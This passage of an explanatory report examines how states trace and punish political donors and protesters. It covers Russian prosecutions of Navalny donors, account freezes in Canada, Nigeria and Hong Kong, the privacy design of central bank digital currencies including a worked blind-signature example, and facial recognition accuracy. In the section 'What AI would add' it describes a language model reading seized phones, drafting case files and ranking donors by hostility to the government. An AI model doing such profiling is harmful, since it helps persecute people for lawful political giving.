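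The search found people whose opposition would otherwise have been hard to see. The defendants include a former central bank employee, a man who worked for a subsidiary of the state nuclear company, and a programmer at the state internet regulator. The programmer received a four-year suspended sentence, according to Meduza's *Senior programmer at Russia's internet regulator is sentenced for donation* (2026). In November 2026 the police arrested Anton Linkvist, whose shops sell military gear. Meduza's *Russia charges Moscow military gear retailer with 'financing extremist activity'* (2026) reports that he had supplied a special forces unit of Russian military intelligence. His name had reportedly appeared in leaked donor data, so he may have been exposed that way rather than by the merchant ID. Kuran described people like these, who privately oppose a government while appearing to support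 it.

### Fines, prison terms and frozen accounts

Mediazona counted 76 criminal cases in 38 regions by August 2025 and at least 225 in 64 regions by April 2026. Courts received two such cases in 2022, four in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 131 in 2025. The true total is almost certainly higher, because courts often do not publish enough to show who received the money. The Moscow Times reported another exiled outlet's claim that about 16,000 cases are active, but could not verify it.

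Most defendants had signed up for monthly payments in the first two days. The payments usually ran for seven months, until Russian cards stopped working abroad. *Prosecutions in cases related to the Anti-Corruption Foundation* (2025), a review by the Russian human rights group Memorial, puts the usual total per defendant between 700 and 7,000 roubles, or roughly $9 to $90.

Of the 167 convictions Mediazona knew of in April 2026, 114 ended in fines, 24 in suspended sentences, five in compulsory labour and 24 in prison terms, four of them for people who had left the country. The fines totalled nearly 40 million roubles, about a hundred times what the defendants had given, and averaged about 350,000 roubles ($4,600).

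A donor's sentence depended much more on the city than on the amount donated. Courts outside Moscow usually imposed fines of 100,000 to 600,000 roubles, while in 2025 Moscow courts nearly always sent donors to prison for three or four years. Moscow accounted for 25 of the 225 cases but half of the prison terms. About one in two cases there had ended in prison, compared with about one in seventeen elsewhere. According to Memorial, people who were fined had given 2,116 roubles on average, and people who went to prison had given 2,422. By spring 2026 Moscow's judges had become less predictable, and one donor got a fine while another got a prison term for giving the same 2,100 roubles.

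In October 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Sofya Rosenfeld, a specialist in Arctic birds, to three and a half years for two payments of 1,000 roubles, about $12 each. Her lawyers argued that she was on an expedition when the ban took effect and could not cancel her regular payments. Mediazona's *Russia turns on its scientists* (2026) notes that the foundation had stopped taking donations through its old system before the ban. But some other defendants also suspect that their old subscriptions carried over without their knowledge.

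Rosenfeld lost the use of her bank accounts almost eight months before the verdict, when Rosfinmonitoring put her on its list of terrorists and extremists, which it can do without a trial. Banks block the accounts of people on the list, who may spend only 10,000 roubles a month on themselves. Alexei Abramov, a supercomputer designer, spent 746 days on the list before a court fined him 150,000 roubles. He described travelling 25 kilometres to a bank branch and waiting for hours to collect his pension. When a case ends in a fine, the freeze may well be the harsher punishment.

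### Doubts about the merchant ID

The prosecutions depend on the claim that the ID V2NI29SJROMGYKY belongs to the foundation alone. Russian courts have accepted this claim based on statements from bank employees, which Mediazona found were copied almost word for word from one case to another. Court documents link the ID to an account at the American bank Wells Fargo, but Memorial found no confirmation from the bank in the case files it saw.

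Stripe's terms suggest that its customers share an account and do not get their own merchant IDs. Memorial concludes that the ID may stand for Stripe itself, in which case a search for it would also return people who had paid for something else. Mediazona tested donations through Stripe and found that one organisation could have different IDs at different times, so a search for a single ID would miss some donations.

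FBK (2025) calls the bank specialists' reports deliberately false. It adds that the money went to an American legal entity that Russia did not ban until June 2023. The second point is more a legal defence than a denial that the defendants donated.

Investigators also look for payments made on 5 or 6 August 2021 and repeated monthly, and Memorial thinks they started with people named in a hacked database of Navalny's supporters. With these clues, most of the identifications are probably correct. One programmer questioned by police checked his bank statements and found that he had donated. But convictions do not show that the identifications are accurate, because Memorial knew of no acquittals and some of the confessions were made under pressure. Police told the same programmer that they were carrying out a "federal programme", and he believed they had a quota to fill.

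Suppose a woman in Kazan began a monthly software subscription through Stripe on 5 August 2021. If the ID is shared, her payments would match on ID, date and pattern. Investigators would then look at her politics. If she followed opposition news, she would be much more likely to face a charge than an equally innocent neighbour who did not.

### What AI would add

AI would help little in finding these donors, because each payment already had a code and the bank already knew the customer's name. It also would not settle who the code belonged to. It could help more by reducing the work of proving what a donor believed, as a newer group of cases shows.

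On 12 June 2023, independent Russian media held "You Are Not Alone", an online fundraiser for political prisoners. Some of the money went through the politician Maxim Katz's DonationAlerts wallet. According to Meduza's *More than 7,500 donors to a political prisoner fundraiser could face prosecution*, none of it reached Navalny's foundation. But the FSB has treated donations to the wallet as donations to the foundation, and has obtained records of about 7,500 of them. One donor received a large fine in summer 2026. Another, who gave 3,000 roubles (about $35), has left Russia and will probably be tried in his absence.

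The Insider's *Russia to prosecute donors to 2023 fundraiser for political prisoners* (2026) describes how investigators built the second case. Rosfinmonitoring traced the payment from the man's card to the wallet, his bank supplied his account records, and a payment company supplied a table of payments the wallet had received. Investigators then reconstructed the fundraiser's web page from an archive and commissioned a linguistic analysis to tie it to the foundation. As evidence of the man's views, they cited posts he had saved, his subscriptions to Mediazona and a human rights group, and comments during the livestream.

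Software could match the payment tables, but people had to read the posts and write up the rest. A language model could read a seized phone's contents in minutes, pick out political messages and draft the case file. It could also rank 7,500 donors by how hostile to the government they seemed, to help police decide whom to visit first. Investigators would still need the phone, and judges would need time to hear the case.

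Court time may already be the main limit on prosecutions. Mediazona estimates that tens of thousands of people donated to the foundation in the seven months after the ban, and prosecutors have ten years to charge them. If there were 20,000 donors, the 225 known cases would cover just over one percent of them. The state can probably identify far more donors than it can try. Court time doesn't limit Rosfinmonitoring's list, and AI could help add people to it.

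### Other searches for supporters

In Belarus, the payment records used against donors often came from social media. After the mass protests of 2020, many Belarusians gave through Facebook to funds that helped people who had lost their jobs or been fined. The Belarusian human rights group Viasna has reported that the security service, the KGB, later summoned donors and pressed some to pay a much larger sum to a state institution to avoid prosecution. If a donation on a social network is public or poorly hidden, the police can identify the donor without requesting bank records.

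American investigators had a stronger reason to look at payments after a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, since many people in it had committed crimes. But the search also covered many people who had not. In 2024 a Republican-led subcommittee of the House of Representatives reported that Bank of America had given the FBI, without a court order, a list of customers who used its cards in the Washington area around that date, which could have included hotel guests or visiting nurses. The bank gave priority to customers who had ever bought a gun with its cards. A senior FBI official withdrew the list as a source of leads because it contained no allegation of a crime.

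In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. In it he directed the Treasury to trace the money behind such violence and to give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports. The memorandum also associates the violence with beliefs that include hostility to capitalism and to Christianity. A cautious bank could therefore report lawful donors to a left-wing group, though the memorandum alone does not show that any bank has done so.

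### Frightening future donors

The prosecutions of Navalny's donors make more sense as punishment, and as a warning to anyone thinking of giving to the opposition now, than as an attempt to cut off their donations. His foundation stopped accepting Russian cards in February 2022, and the first criminal cases began that August, by which time those donations had already stopped.

The threat is substantial even though few donors face trial. A one-in-a-hundred chance of the average fine is an expected loss of 3,500 roubles, more than the typical defendant gave, and that excludes the risk of prison and frozen accounts. The fundraiser cases also put people at risk who never gave to a banned group. If a donation for prisoners' food parcels can be reclassified three years later as a donation to extremists, a careful person will avoid any cause the government might come to dislike.

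It is harder to establish whether Russians give less. The 2023 fundraiser collected 39.4 million roubles, about $480,000, after the first prosecutions had begun. But some of that came from abroad, and only a few cases had reached court by then. Mediazona says its donations have not recovered to their pre-war level, but Visa and Mastercard also left Russia in 2022, which would have reduced donations anyway. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of fear from the effect of losing a way to pay.

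There is better evidence that the prosecutions have changed how organisers and defendants behave. Some defendants have given money to Russia's war effort in the hope of a lighter sentence, though one who gave more than 10,000 roubles still got four years. Ivan Zhdanov, the foundation's former director, now calls the 2021 fundraising drive "ill-advised". The organisers of the 2023 fundraiser have advised people who gave with foreign cards to avoid Russia and Belarus, because border officers might find traces of the payment on their phones. Donors also have reason to fear people outside government. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Hackers expose donor data from Russian fundraisers for Ukrainians, political prisoners* that in August intruders obtained some donors' email addresses and the last four digits of some cards.

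### Freezing a protest's money

Canada used bank records mainly to pressure protesters the police already knew. In late January 2022, thousands of people and hundreds of vehicles arrived in Ottawa to oppose Covid-19 rules. Lorries blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks, and other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks to stop dealing with people involved in the banned protests and to tell the police or the intelligence service about their property.

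The police sent the banks details of about 57 people and organisations, and the banks temporarily froze about 257 accounts between 15 and 23 February, according to Canadian Lawyer. In Russia, the banks had given names to the police. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official from Canada's financial intelligence agency told a parliamentary committee that the agency had received no list of donors and did not use leaked ones. He thought many donors had been fed up with Covid-19 and had given small amounts of their own money.

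During the convoy protest, residents of central Ottawa endured harassment, assaults and constant horns, and protesters flooded the city's emergency services with calls. At the Coutts border crossing in Alberta, police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. The government had good reason to act, and few people would say a convoy had a right to block an international bridge. But police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest crossing, the day before the government declared an emergency, using ordinary powers and a court injunction.

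A judge ruled against the government in January 2024, finding that there had been no national emergency, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed in January 2026. The appeal court found that the economic order had a pressing aim but violated the right against unreasonable searches. The order required banks to disclose the property of anyone they had "reason to believe" was covered, without a warrant or a set procedure. An official inquiry had concluded in 2023 that there had been a national emergency, and Bronskill's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (2026) reports that the court agreed in October to hear the government's case. The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) argues that sharing the information was reasonable and that criminal law standards should not apply. Howard Sapers, whose organisation brought one of the challenges, accepts in CCLA's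 *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) that extreme circumstances can require such powers.

These rulings may restrain the next Canadian government, but they came too late to help the people whose accounts were frozen for about a week in 2022. The freeze was one of several pressures on the protesters and probably did not end the protest by itself. Police cleared central Ottawa within days, which makes the effects of these pressures nearly impossible to separate.

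In October 2020, young Nigerians protested across the country against police brutality. In November, after the main protests had ended, Nigeria's central bank persuaded a court to freeze the accounts of 20 people and organisations for 90 days over suspected terrorist financing. The freeze came too late to stop those protests, but it kept organisers from their money until the court lifted it in February 2021. Some organisers had already turned to bitcoin when their ordinary donation channels closed.

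In December 2019, during the city's protests, Hong Kong police arrested four people connected with Spark Alliance, a fund that helped arrested protesters with legal costs, and froze about HK$70 million (roughly $9 million). The police alleged money laundering and said that some of the money had gone into personal insurance products. If they were right, the conduct was illegal and also wronged the donors. The freeze deprived protesters of money for lawyers whether or not the allegation was true.

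## What central bank digital currencies reveal about the payer

Canada's government needed the banks' help to freeze the convoy protesters' accounts in February 2022. The police sent names to the banks, and the banks found the accounts. A central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is digital money that a central bank issues for public use, could remove that step. A CBDC is a debt of the central bank, like a banknote, whereas money in an ordinary account is a debt of the customer's bank. The central bank may therefore also run the system that records every payment.

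Critics see central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) as a tool for watching and punishing people, while central banks often describe them as a digital form of cash. How much a CBDC reveals about the payer depends on its design. Cryptographers worked out more than forty years ago how a bank could issue digital coins that it cannot trace, but the digital euro, the digital rouble and China's e-CNY do not use that method for ordinary online payments.

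### Who sees a payment

The table shows what each party would learn if a nurse gave €40, or the same value in another currency, to her colleagues' strike fund. The two digital euro rows describe plans, since nobody can use that currency yet.

| How she pays | The fund sees | Her bank or provider sees | The central bank sees | The state can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Her face, at most | Her earlier withdrawal | Nothing | The withdrawal |
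| Card | Card details, sometimes her name | Her name, the fund, the amount, the time | Usually only totals owed between banks | Her bank's record |
| Digital euro, online | The payment | Her name, the fund, the amount, the time | The amount, with codes for names | Her provider's record, and perhaps the central one |
| Digital euro, offline | The payment | When she loaded her device | Money issued and money returned | The loading record |
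| Digital rouble | The payment | What she does through its app | Both wallets and the amount | Both records |
| e-CNY, smallest wallet | The payment | Her phone number, the fund, the amount | The transfer between wallets | Both records, and her name from the phone company |

Even cash leaves some traces. A bank could record the serial numbers of the notes it hands out and check them when they come back, and police occasionally ask banks to do this. But shops do not record serial numbers, and a note may pass through many hands before it returns. In *The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality*, an expert opinion for the European Data Protection Board, Jager argues that digital money needs stronger protection than cash does. People cannot see what their phones are doing, so hidden tracking would be easier to build and harder to notice.

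### A coin that the bank signs without seeing

The American cryptographer David Chaum proposed an untraceable digital coin in 1982. It relies on a blind signature, which lets a bank sign a coin without seeing it. In Jager's analogy, the customer seals a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and the bank signs the outside, so the signature is copied onto the letter.

The digital version uses remainders. Everybody knows two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, and only the bank knows a third, d = 7. If someone cubes a whole number smaller than 33, raises the result to the seventh power and divides by 33, the remainder is the number she started with. The nurse withdraws a €1 coin in four steps, and the fund then checks it:

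1. Choose. Her phone picks a random serial number for the coin, m = 5, and a random blinding factor, r = 2.
2. Blind. The phone multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40. Dividing by 33 leaves 7, and the phone sends 7 to the bank.
3. Sign. The bank takes €1 from her account and raises 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28. The bank sends back 28.
4. Unblind. The phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on the number 5.
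5. Check. When she pays, the fund cubes 14 and gets 2,744. Dividing by 33 leaves 5, which matches the serial number, so the coin is genuine.

The method works because the bank computes (m·rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ·r. Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m.

When the fund deposits the coin, the bank sees 5 and 14 for the first time. It can confirm its own signature but cannot tell who withdrew the coin. Suppose a plumber withdrew €1 on the same day and sent the bank the number 10. The nurse's 7 is a blinded 5 if her blinding factor was 2. The plumber's 10 is a blinded 5 if his was 29, since 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 and 5 times 2 is 10. The bank's records fit both customers equally well, and no amount of computing power could show which of them withdrew the coin. The anonymity set is everyone who had withdrawn a €1 coin by then.

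A real bank would use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the secret 7. It would also make customers scramble the serial number in a fixed way before the bank signs it. Otherwise, a forger could pick 2 as a signature, cube it, and have a valid coin with serial number 8 that the bank never issued.

Blind signatures do not hide amounts or times. If the nurse withdraws 37 coins at noon and the fund deposits 37 an hour later, the bank can guess that she paid the fund. Putting the month of withdrawal on each coin lets the bank throw away old lists of spent coins, but Jager notes that it also shrinks the anonymity set to people who withdrew coins in that month.

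In the basic scheme, a fund that collects donations has to deposit what it receives, so the bank knows how much the fund collects but not who gave it. Some designers want this because it exposes shops that evade tax and traffickers who need to deposit their proceeds. GNU Taler, a free software payment system, works this way, and the Bank for International Settlements tested the approach for central banks in 2023. This design would have kept the names of Alexei Navalny's donors out of the payment records, though a government could still have seized his foundation's account.

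### Spending the same coin twice

Double spending means paying two people with copies of the same digital coin. The nurse's coin is a pair of numbers, 5 and 14, which a phone can copy as easily as a photograph.

If the fund has an internet connection, the bank can stop a coin from being spent twice by keeping a list of spent serial numbers. It accepts the first deposit of number 5 and refuses any later one. Jager notes that only the recipient has to be online, as with a shop's card terminal, and that the bank can check the coin without knowing who paid. This fails when neither side has a connection, for example at a rally where the phone network is overloaded or the government has shut it down.

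A cheat paying offline could then give copies of one €50 coin to a hundred street traders. Each would verify the bank's signature and hand over the goods, and 99 of them would later find out that their copy was worthless. Designers have two main defences against this.

One way to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice is secure hardware, a chip in a phone or card that stores the coins, refuses to export them and deletes each one as the owner spends it. This is harder than protecting the secret key in a bank card, because the card's owner has no wish to break into it, while a cheat with a digital wallet has a strong motive and unlimited time. Researchers have extracted secret keys from smart cards by measuring how much electricity the chips use, and have broken the protected areas of phones and computers in many other ways.

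Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2026), who work at Germany's central bank, call double spending a structural risk of offline payment in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments*. They conclude that secure hardware, or something equivalent, is necessary, and that everyone must then trust the chip makers as well as the central bank.

The hardware can also weaken anonymity. Before accepting a coin, the recipient's phone has to check that the payer's device is genuine. If every device proved this with its own certificate, the recipient's phone would hold data that pointed to the payer. Manufacturers could give thousands of devices the same certificate, but then the central bank could not block one compromised device without blocking all the others that share its certificate.

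The other defence is to expose cheats afterwards. In a simplified version, each coin conceals its owner's account number behind a random secret. Suppose a cheat's account number is 6 and the secret in his coin is 4. Whenever he pays with the coin, the recipient's phone sends a random number c, and his phone must reply with the remainder when 4 + 6c is divided by 11. The bank's signature prevents him from giving a false answer.

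He pays one trader, whose phone sends the challenge 2, and replies with 5. That reply is consistent with any account number, because the secret could be anything. He then spends a copy of the coin with another trader, whose phone sends 5, and replies with 1. When both coins reach the bank, it can remove the secret by subtracting one reply from the other. The challenges differ by 3 and the replies by −4, which is equivalent to 7 when only remainders after division by 11 count. Three times the account number must therefore leave a remainder of 7, so the account number is 6. Someone who spends each coin once gives the bank only one equation per coin, so she stays anonymous.

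The bank learns the cheat's name only after the fraud. By then he may have emptied his account or left the country, and he may have opened the account with a stolen identity. Limits on how much a device can hold reduce the damage, but Jager warns that a broken device may not enforce them. He thinks an anonymous offline currency is feasible if it combines hardware, cryptography and limits.

### The digital euro

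The European Central Bank (ECB) plans to offer both an online and an offline digital euro. For online payments, a user opens an account with a bank or another payment provider. According to *Confidentiality in the Digital Euro* (2026), by the French data protection authority (CNIL) and its German counterpart, the provider checks the user's identity and can see her payments. It replaces her name with a code before passing each payment to the central banks' system, which moves money from one code to another. The ECB says it could not directly link payments to particular people.

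For offline payments, the money is stored on a phone or card and moves directly to another device nearby. Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026) quotes the ECB's promise of "cash-like privacy levels", with only the payer and the payee knowing the details. Users would still have to identify themselves when they load money onto a device or pay it back into an account.

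Cannataci, Fehrensen and colleagues (2026) dispute both promises in *Digital Euro*. At least two of them have worked on GNU Taler, so they have a rival design to defend, but their objections do not depend on that design.

They argue that online payments would give the ECB a central database of who pays whom. It would contain codes instead of names, but linking one payment to a person would reveal all the others under the same code. Suppose an officer sees a woman pay €3.80 at a café at 8:14. Only one payment in the database matches, so he has her code, and with it her newspaper subscription, her union dues and her trips to another city. A few such observations are usually enough to identify someone, even when the times are approximate. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four purchases singled out 90 percent of the 1.1 million people in a set of card records without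 names.

Cannataci and colleagues think this would be worse for privacy than the present system, because thousands of separate banks now keep payment records in formats that do not match. The difference is smaller for card payments. Two foreign companies handled 61 percent of them in the euro area in 2022, according to CNIL, and these companies already see long payment histories attached to card numbers, which work much like the ECB's codes. However, the ECB is a public body, and European governments could require it by law to open its records. The critics say that politicians are already discussing access for the police and intelligence services.

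The data protection authorities warn that someone could match fixed codes with outside data, and recommend codes that change at regular intervals. If the code changed each month, the woman's payment at the café would reveal only that month's payments. The European Data Protection Board has also proposed a privacy threshold, below which providers would not monitor online payments. CNIL wants the threshold to be high enough for everyday purchases and suggests basing it on the value of banknotes. The threshold might protect the nurse more than changing codes would, because her provider already knows her name. It would protect her fully only if the provider also kept no record of small payments.

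Critics of the offline version object that somebody will eventually break the hardware. The ECB has ruled out protected areas inside ordinary processors, which attackers have broken with software alone. It has kept dedicated chips as an option. Attacks on those have mostly required physical access, which the owner of a wallet has. A single successful attack could let someone copy money without limit, and the central bank might have to disable every device of the same type.

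The ECB plans to check for forgeries when offline money returns to an account. Cannataci and colleagues doubt that it can do this while keeping offline payments completely anonymous. They also cite a theorem about networks to argue that secure offline payment is impossible. Jager accepts the theorem but replies that it applies only to systems without secure hardware. Both sides agree that this hardware might fail, and differ mainly over how well caps and later checks could limit the damage.

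If the offline version works as promised, it could replace the nurses' cash bucket. Colleagues would tap their phones against the treasurer's, and no bank would learn who gave. But negotiators are discussing a limit between €500 and €3,000 on what one person may hold in digital euros, and the offline limit could be lower. A treasurer who collected €11,000 would have to deposit money in her bank account at least three times before she finished. People may also use the online version because it refills automatically from their bank accounts.

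The digital euro might launch without its offline version. Freshfields' *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two negotiating texts, reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both want online and offline versions. They have not settled how the choice between the versions will work at launch, or exactly which personal data the providers and central banks may process. The Parliament wants the system to verify payments without exposing personal data, according to a summary of its position published by Mondo Visione.

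In the latest vote, on 9 July 2026, the Parliament decided by 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, to open negotiations with the Council on the digital euro. The count comes from *EU Parliament sends digital euro into final negotiations* (2026), a statement by Positive Money Europe, a campaign group that welcomed the result. The EU has promised to agree the law by the end of 2026, Euronews reported in November in *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). A pilot with 36 payment providers and central bank staff should start in the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The ECB wants to be ready to issue the currency in 2029.

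### The digital rouble

Russia has moved faster. On 1 September 2026 its largest banks had to start offering digital roubles to customers, and merchants with yearly revenue above 120 million roubles (about $1.4 million) had to start accepting them. The requirements extend to other banks with a full licence and merchants with revenue above 30 million roubles in September 2027, and to nearly everyone else in September 2028. Customers do not have to use the currency.

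The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, keeps every digital rouble wallet on its own platform, and customers reach their wallets through their commercial banks' apps. The commercial banks check identities and watch for suspicious payments, while the Bank of Russia holds the accounts of identified users and processes each transfer. It therefore does not have to work out who is behind a code, as the ECB would have to.

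The digital rouble would have made the search for Navalny's donors easier. Investigators had to infer the recipient from a merchant ID, whereas the digital rouble platform would show the wallets on both sides of a payment. But Navalny's foundation could never have opened a wallet on the platform, and Russia's financial watchdog already had access to all bank transactions. For Russian dissenters, the main change is that the state gets tidier versions of records it could mostly read before.

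Few people have used the digital ruble so far. In the first two months, people and organisations opened just over 300,000 wallets and made 235,000 transactions, less than one per wallet, according to Bank of Russia figures cited in Алешин (2026), *"Известия": цифровым рублем обзавелись более 300 тысяч граждан и организаций РФ*. The most common transaction was adding money to a wallet. The main obstacle seems to be that users gain nothing, since the wallets pay no interest. By 10 November, 38 banks had connected to the platform, according to Lenta.ru.

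In December the Bank of Russia mentioned more than 15,000 operations worth 10 million roubles, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россияне совершили более 15 тысяч операций цифровыми рублями* (2026). That number must cover a shorter period or a narrower kind of payment, so it does not show that use has fallen. The average of about 670 roubles, or $8, suggests that these users were trying the currency out. Offline payments and smart contracts, programs that release money when set conditions are met, are still to come, according to Izvestia.

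### China's e-CNY

China's central bank began public trials of its digital yuan, the e-CNY, in 2020. Authorised banks provide the wallets. In a 2021 white paper, the central bank called its approach to privacy "managed anonymity", meaning that small payments are anonymous and large ones are traceable under the law.

China's digital yuan has four tiers of wallet, and the tiers with higher limits require more identification. A user can open the smallest with only a phone number. When the central bank set the tiers, this wallet could hold 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and pay out up to 2,000 yuan at a time and 5,000 yuan a day. The next tier requires an identity document, and the one above it also requires a linked bank account. The top tier has no fixed limit, but the user has to open it in person at a bank.

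Chinese phone companies must check the identity of everyone who buys a SIM card, so the smallest wallet, which is tied to a phone number, is pseudonymous at best. Mu Changchun, who led the central bank's digital currency institute, has argued that the law forbids phone companies from giving customers' details to third parties, including the central bank. That may restrain the central bank, but the police can ask the phone company for the customer's name. The system also has a centre that registers transfers and another that analyses payment data for signs of crime.

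Managed anonymity does give users some privacy from companies. Users can create sub-wallets for particular online shops, so the shops receive payment without learning the customer's card or phone number. Someone more worried about advertisers than the police may well gain privacy by switching from a private payment app to the digital currency.

In January 2026, Chinese banks began paying interest on e-CNY held in wallets tied to a verified identity. The smallest wallets earn nothing. The rates are tiny, but they reward people for identifying themselves.

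The e-CNY is by far the largest CBDC in use. By the end of November 2025, people had opened about 230 million personal wallets, and the system had processed 3.48 billion transactions worth 16.7 trillion yuan. The average transaction was about 4,800 yuan, far more than an everyday purchase, so companies and government bodies probably account for much of the value. Chinese payment companies such as Alipay and WeChat Pay processed about 1.2 trillion payments in 2023, or 3.4 billion a day, roughly as many as the e-CNY had processed in total. Their apps already identify users, so most of what the Chinese state can learn about everyday spending still comes from them.

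### American opposition and low uptake

The United States has rejected a CBDC, partly to protect privacy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to establish, issue or promote one, citing threats to individual privacy, financial stability and national sovereignty. In July 2025 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 210 to pass the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act, which would write a ban into law.

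In the same week, Congress approved rules for stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to check their customers and to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. American politicians rejected public digital money as a surveillance risk but endorsed private digital money that the state can freeze. Their decision also worried European governments. BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) describes the digital euro as a way to rely less on American credit cards while transatlantic relations are strained.

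Elsewhere, people have mostly ignored CBDCs. The Bahamas launched the Sand Dollar in October 2020, and several years later it still made up less than one percent of the country's currency. Nigeria launched the eNaira in 2021, and a study for the International Monetary Fund found that 98.5 percent of wallets went unused in a typical week of the first year. Most people in these countries who wanted to pay by phone could already do so, and those who preferred cash had no reason to change.

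A digital currency that few people want poses little threat to dissenters, but governments can push people into using it by restricting the alternatives. In early 2023 Nigeria replaced its banknotes so abruptly that people queued for days to get cash, and riots broke out in several cities. The number of eNaira wallets rose about twelvefold, to 13 million, and many of their owners may have had no other way to pay.

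### What a CBDC adds to existing records

Banks and card companies already identify nearly everyone who pays electronically. Without a CBDC, Russia prosecuted political donors, Canada froze protesters' accounts and Bank of America gave the FBI a list of customers. CBDCs are therefore uniquely dangerous only if they let governments do something they could not already do. They might let a government see payments centrally, freeze money directly or set conditions on how it is spent.

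Central visibility means one institution can see everyone's payments. An American investigator who wants to know who paid a strike fund now has to find the fund's bank, and may then have to ask the donors' banks for more information. With a central record, she could search once, or list everyone who paid both a bail fund and a banned newspaper. Such a record would remove much of the practical obscurity that scattered records provide.

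How much a central bank digital currency (CBDC) adds to existing surveillance of payers depends on the country. It adds little in Russia. In the euro area it could add a great deal if payers' codes stay fixed and the police gain access, but much less if the codes change often and the law bars police access. A CBDC built on blind signatures would reveal less about payers than cards do now.

If a central bank holds named wallets, the state could freeze money directly, without asking a commercial bank to do it, and could block a thousand wallets in a moment. Canada had to go through its banks to freeze accounts, which left room for mistakes and delay. In Russia, a 2023 law already lets bailiffs take digital roubles from people whose bank accounts do not cover what they owe, which would include a donor with an unpaid fine.

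The ECB's codes would also give some protection here, because the ECB could not tell which wallet belonged to a protester unless her provider told it. Money on an offline device would be even harder to freeze, although the central bank could refuse to take it back. Losing a wallet that holds at most €3,000 would also do her less harm than losing the account that receives her salary. The threat would be greater if people kept most of their money in the CBDC, but the holding limit prevents that.

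Programmable money works only under set conditions, such as before a certain date or in certain shops. China has used it in trials of its digital currency, e-CNY. In October 2020 the city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in e-CNY to spend at selected shops within about a week. The aim was to help local businesses, but the same technique could block payments to a banned organisation, or stop a payer's money from working outside their home district on the day of a march. Blocking a payment requires no prosecution, so it would avoid the shortage of court time that seems to limit Russia's donor cases.

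Governments and companies can already restrict many payments without a CBDC. From 2016, Australia put 80 percent of some people's welfare payments on a bank card that could not be used for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals, until a new government ended the scheme. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents, though no court had ordered them to. A government could use a CBDC to apply such restrictions to everybody's money at once, without relying on companies that might refuse.

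According to CNIL, the draft European law would prevent anyone from restricting digital euros to particular goods or services. A later parliament that wanted to control spending could repeal that rule, but it could also pass a law restricting bank card spending.

The value of keeping private companies between the payer and the state also depends on whether they ever refuse the state's requests, and Bank of America did not. A bank in that position mostly slows the state down, and a determined government can get past it. A dissenter gets more protection from being able to pay another way, so a CBDC threatens her most where shops and banks have stopped handling cash.

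## Identifying people in crowds

A nurse who drops cash into a strike fund's bucket leaves no payment record, but she has to stand in the street to do it. In 1773, Boston's governor could not identify which of several thousand people had boarded the tea ships. Police today can film a crowd, compare the faces with stored photographs, and look up which phones and cars were nearby.

### How facial recognition works

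The software identifies a face in four steps:

1. Detect. It finds each face in the picture, then crops and rotates it so that the eyes and mouth sit in a standard position.
2. Convert. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, known as a template. Two photographs of one person should give similar lists.
3. Compare. The software scores how similar the new template is to each stored one. The stored faces may be a watchlist, meaning the set of people the police are looking for, or a database of nearly everyone, such as a country's passport photographs.
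4. Apply a threshold. Any score above it counts as a match.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, points out that the system's owner chooses the threshold. A high threshold produces few false matches but misses more people. Some police searches use no threshold. The software returns the eight or so most similar faces for an officer to judge, and all of them are wrong if the right person is not in the database.

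Grother tests these algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by searching for faces among as many as 12 million people. In NIST's July 2024 results, the best software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). NIST compares companies at a threshold that gives a false match in three of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. Errors are still falling. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells the software, announced that its errors on visa and border photographs had dropped by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

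Grother also put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched with later pictures. Ten algorithms ranked him first from a photograph taken in full profile and from one taken 17 years after the portrait. He concludes that, with a few exceptions such as twins, a leading algorithm will always identify a person if the database holds a reasonably recent photograph of them and the new image is good enough.

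### Why street images do worse

Street images are often too poor for accurate face recognition. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present. Street cameras are mounted high, and the people below them look at their phones, move, or stand behind someone taller. NIST has a separate test for video that includes people more than 300 metres away.

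Some of these obstacles matter less than they used to. According to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*, Grother once described people who hide behind sunglasses and baseball caps as the hardest of all to identify. Software from about 2023 found him among the 12 million from a picture of him wearing sunglasses.

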